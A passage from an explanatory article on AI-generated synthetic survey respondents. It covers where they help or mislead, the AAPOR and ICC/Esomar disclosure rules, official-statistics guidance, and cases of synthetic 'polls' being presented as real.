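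A survey office knows whom it asked, so besides reweighting the answers, it can send interviewers back to some of the people who didn't reply to see how they differ. These corrections are often inadequate, but researchers have no equivalent for a model, because its answers don't come from any list of people. Rothschild and colleagues also suspect that generated answers are least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach, which is where models would save the most money.

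Where no survey exists, a generated household can be better than nothing if it is clearly labelled and the decision doesn't depend on how common such households are. An office planning a country's first time-use survey could generate a few hundred days to test its diary. It might discover that the form has no place for a shift that runs past midnight, or for a child who sleeps at a grandmother's house. Rothschild and colleagues similarly describe using generated answers to find broken questionnaire logic before any human sees it. An engineer designing a village's electricity supply could use generated households to check whether it would cope if every household cooked at once.

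Using generated data to divide a budget between regions is riskier, because the shares decide who gets the money. A blank cell in a table at least shows that a survey is needed. If a ministry fills the cell with a generated figure, it may no longer see a reason to pay for that survey. Anderson and colleagues similarly recommend using generated answers as a supplement or a provisional source, not as a replacement.

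### Rules for labels

Two professional codes now cover synthetic respondents. AAPOR's members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June 2026, and the International Chamber of Commerce publishes an international code with Esomar, a worldwide association of market researchers (ICC/Esomar, 2025).

| | AAPOR | ICC/Esomar |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying generated cases | Researchers must identify them as created through AI, and must say so clearly if a sample mixes them with people | Researchers must tell the client about any synthetic data or personas |
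| Words | Researchers should not call AI-created data a "poll" or "survey" | No rule |
| Method | Researchers must describe how they generated the responses and what task the AI performed | When publishing, researchers and clients must disclose whether synthetic data played a "significant role" |
| Human part | Researchers must give the number of human responses, and any human oversight or validation | Researchers must state the extent of human oversight |
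| Limits | Researchers must acknowledge the limits of the design, including those of AI tools | Researchers must be open about gaps in the data or in the groups it represents |

AAPOR's rules are stricter, mainly because ICC/Esomar leaves researchers to judge what counts as significant. AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), the separate checklist for its transparency programme, also requires a description of how responses were generated. AAPOR (2026) says it has dropped its five-year cycle for revising the code because AI is changing too quickly.

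Neither code requires researchers to compare generated answers with real ones. Under AAPOR's rules, a company can even report that it doesn't know whether anyone validated the generated answers. But the AAPOR code forbids claims about a population that the sampling method doesn't justify, which should rule out calling generated answers representative without evidence.

Using people's answers to build synthetic respondents also raises questions of consent. The Insights Association's *Code in Action*, guidance from an American trade body, advises researchers to tell participants plainly if their data may be used in a simulation, and to think carefully about using older data whose consent forms don't mention this use.

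Official statisticians have written less specific rules. In the United Kingdom, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) describes AI use in official statistics as still limited and mostly confined to research, testing and administrative support. The regulator expects producers to treat AI like any other statistical model and is updating its guidance, but has no separate rule for synthetic respondents. The general duty, set out in the UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025), is for producers to describe uncertainty and bias in their estimates.

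*Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics* (Turner, Stoel and de Wolf, 2026), a discussion paper for the Dutch statistical office, proposes keeping the term "synthetic data" for data from a model fitted to real individual records. It calls data produced from published totals "simulated", and favours releasing the totals themselves instead, so that nobody reads more into the data than the totals contain. It also warns that the public may mistake a synthetic file for a real one. The paper's terms don't fit language models neatly, because it also classes generative AI output as synthetic.

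The ban on the word "poll" responds to an existing practice. In March 2026, the poll-tracking site 50+1 (2026) explained why it would not collect "synthetic polls". One release had presented results as a poll and disclosed only at the bottom that the company Aaru had interviewed artificial "agents", so a reader who stopped at the headline would have missed the disclosure.

People also often repeat numbers without the notes that explain them. In August 2026, AAPOR (2026) condemned an organisation for inventing polls as a "social experiment". At least one news outlet, some poll aggregators and a political candidate had passed the polls on. AAPOR's statement does not mention AI, but generated results could spread the same way. According to the OECD, more people now get official figures through chatbots, which often leave out the footnotes and sometimes the name of the source.

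Codes for pollsters and market researchers also don't bind the energy engineers and geographers who produce much of the generated household data. The Colorado–Mississippi study, which came out a month before AAPOR's members changed the code, even uses the term "survey data" for its output in its title. A useful label for the six-country dataset could state in a few lines that a language model invented the families, that no member of any household answered a question, and that the number of families of each type does not estimate how common that type is. The label would be safer in a column of the data file than in a separate document, which is easily lost.
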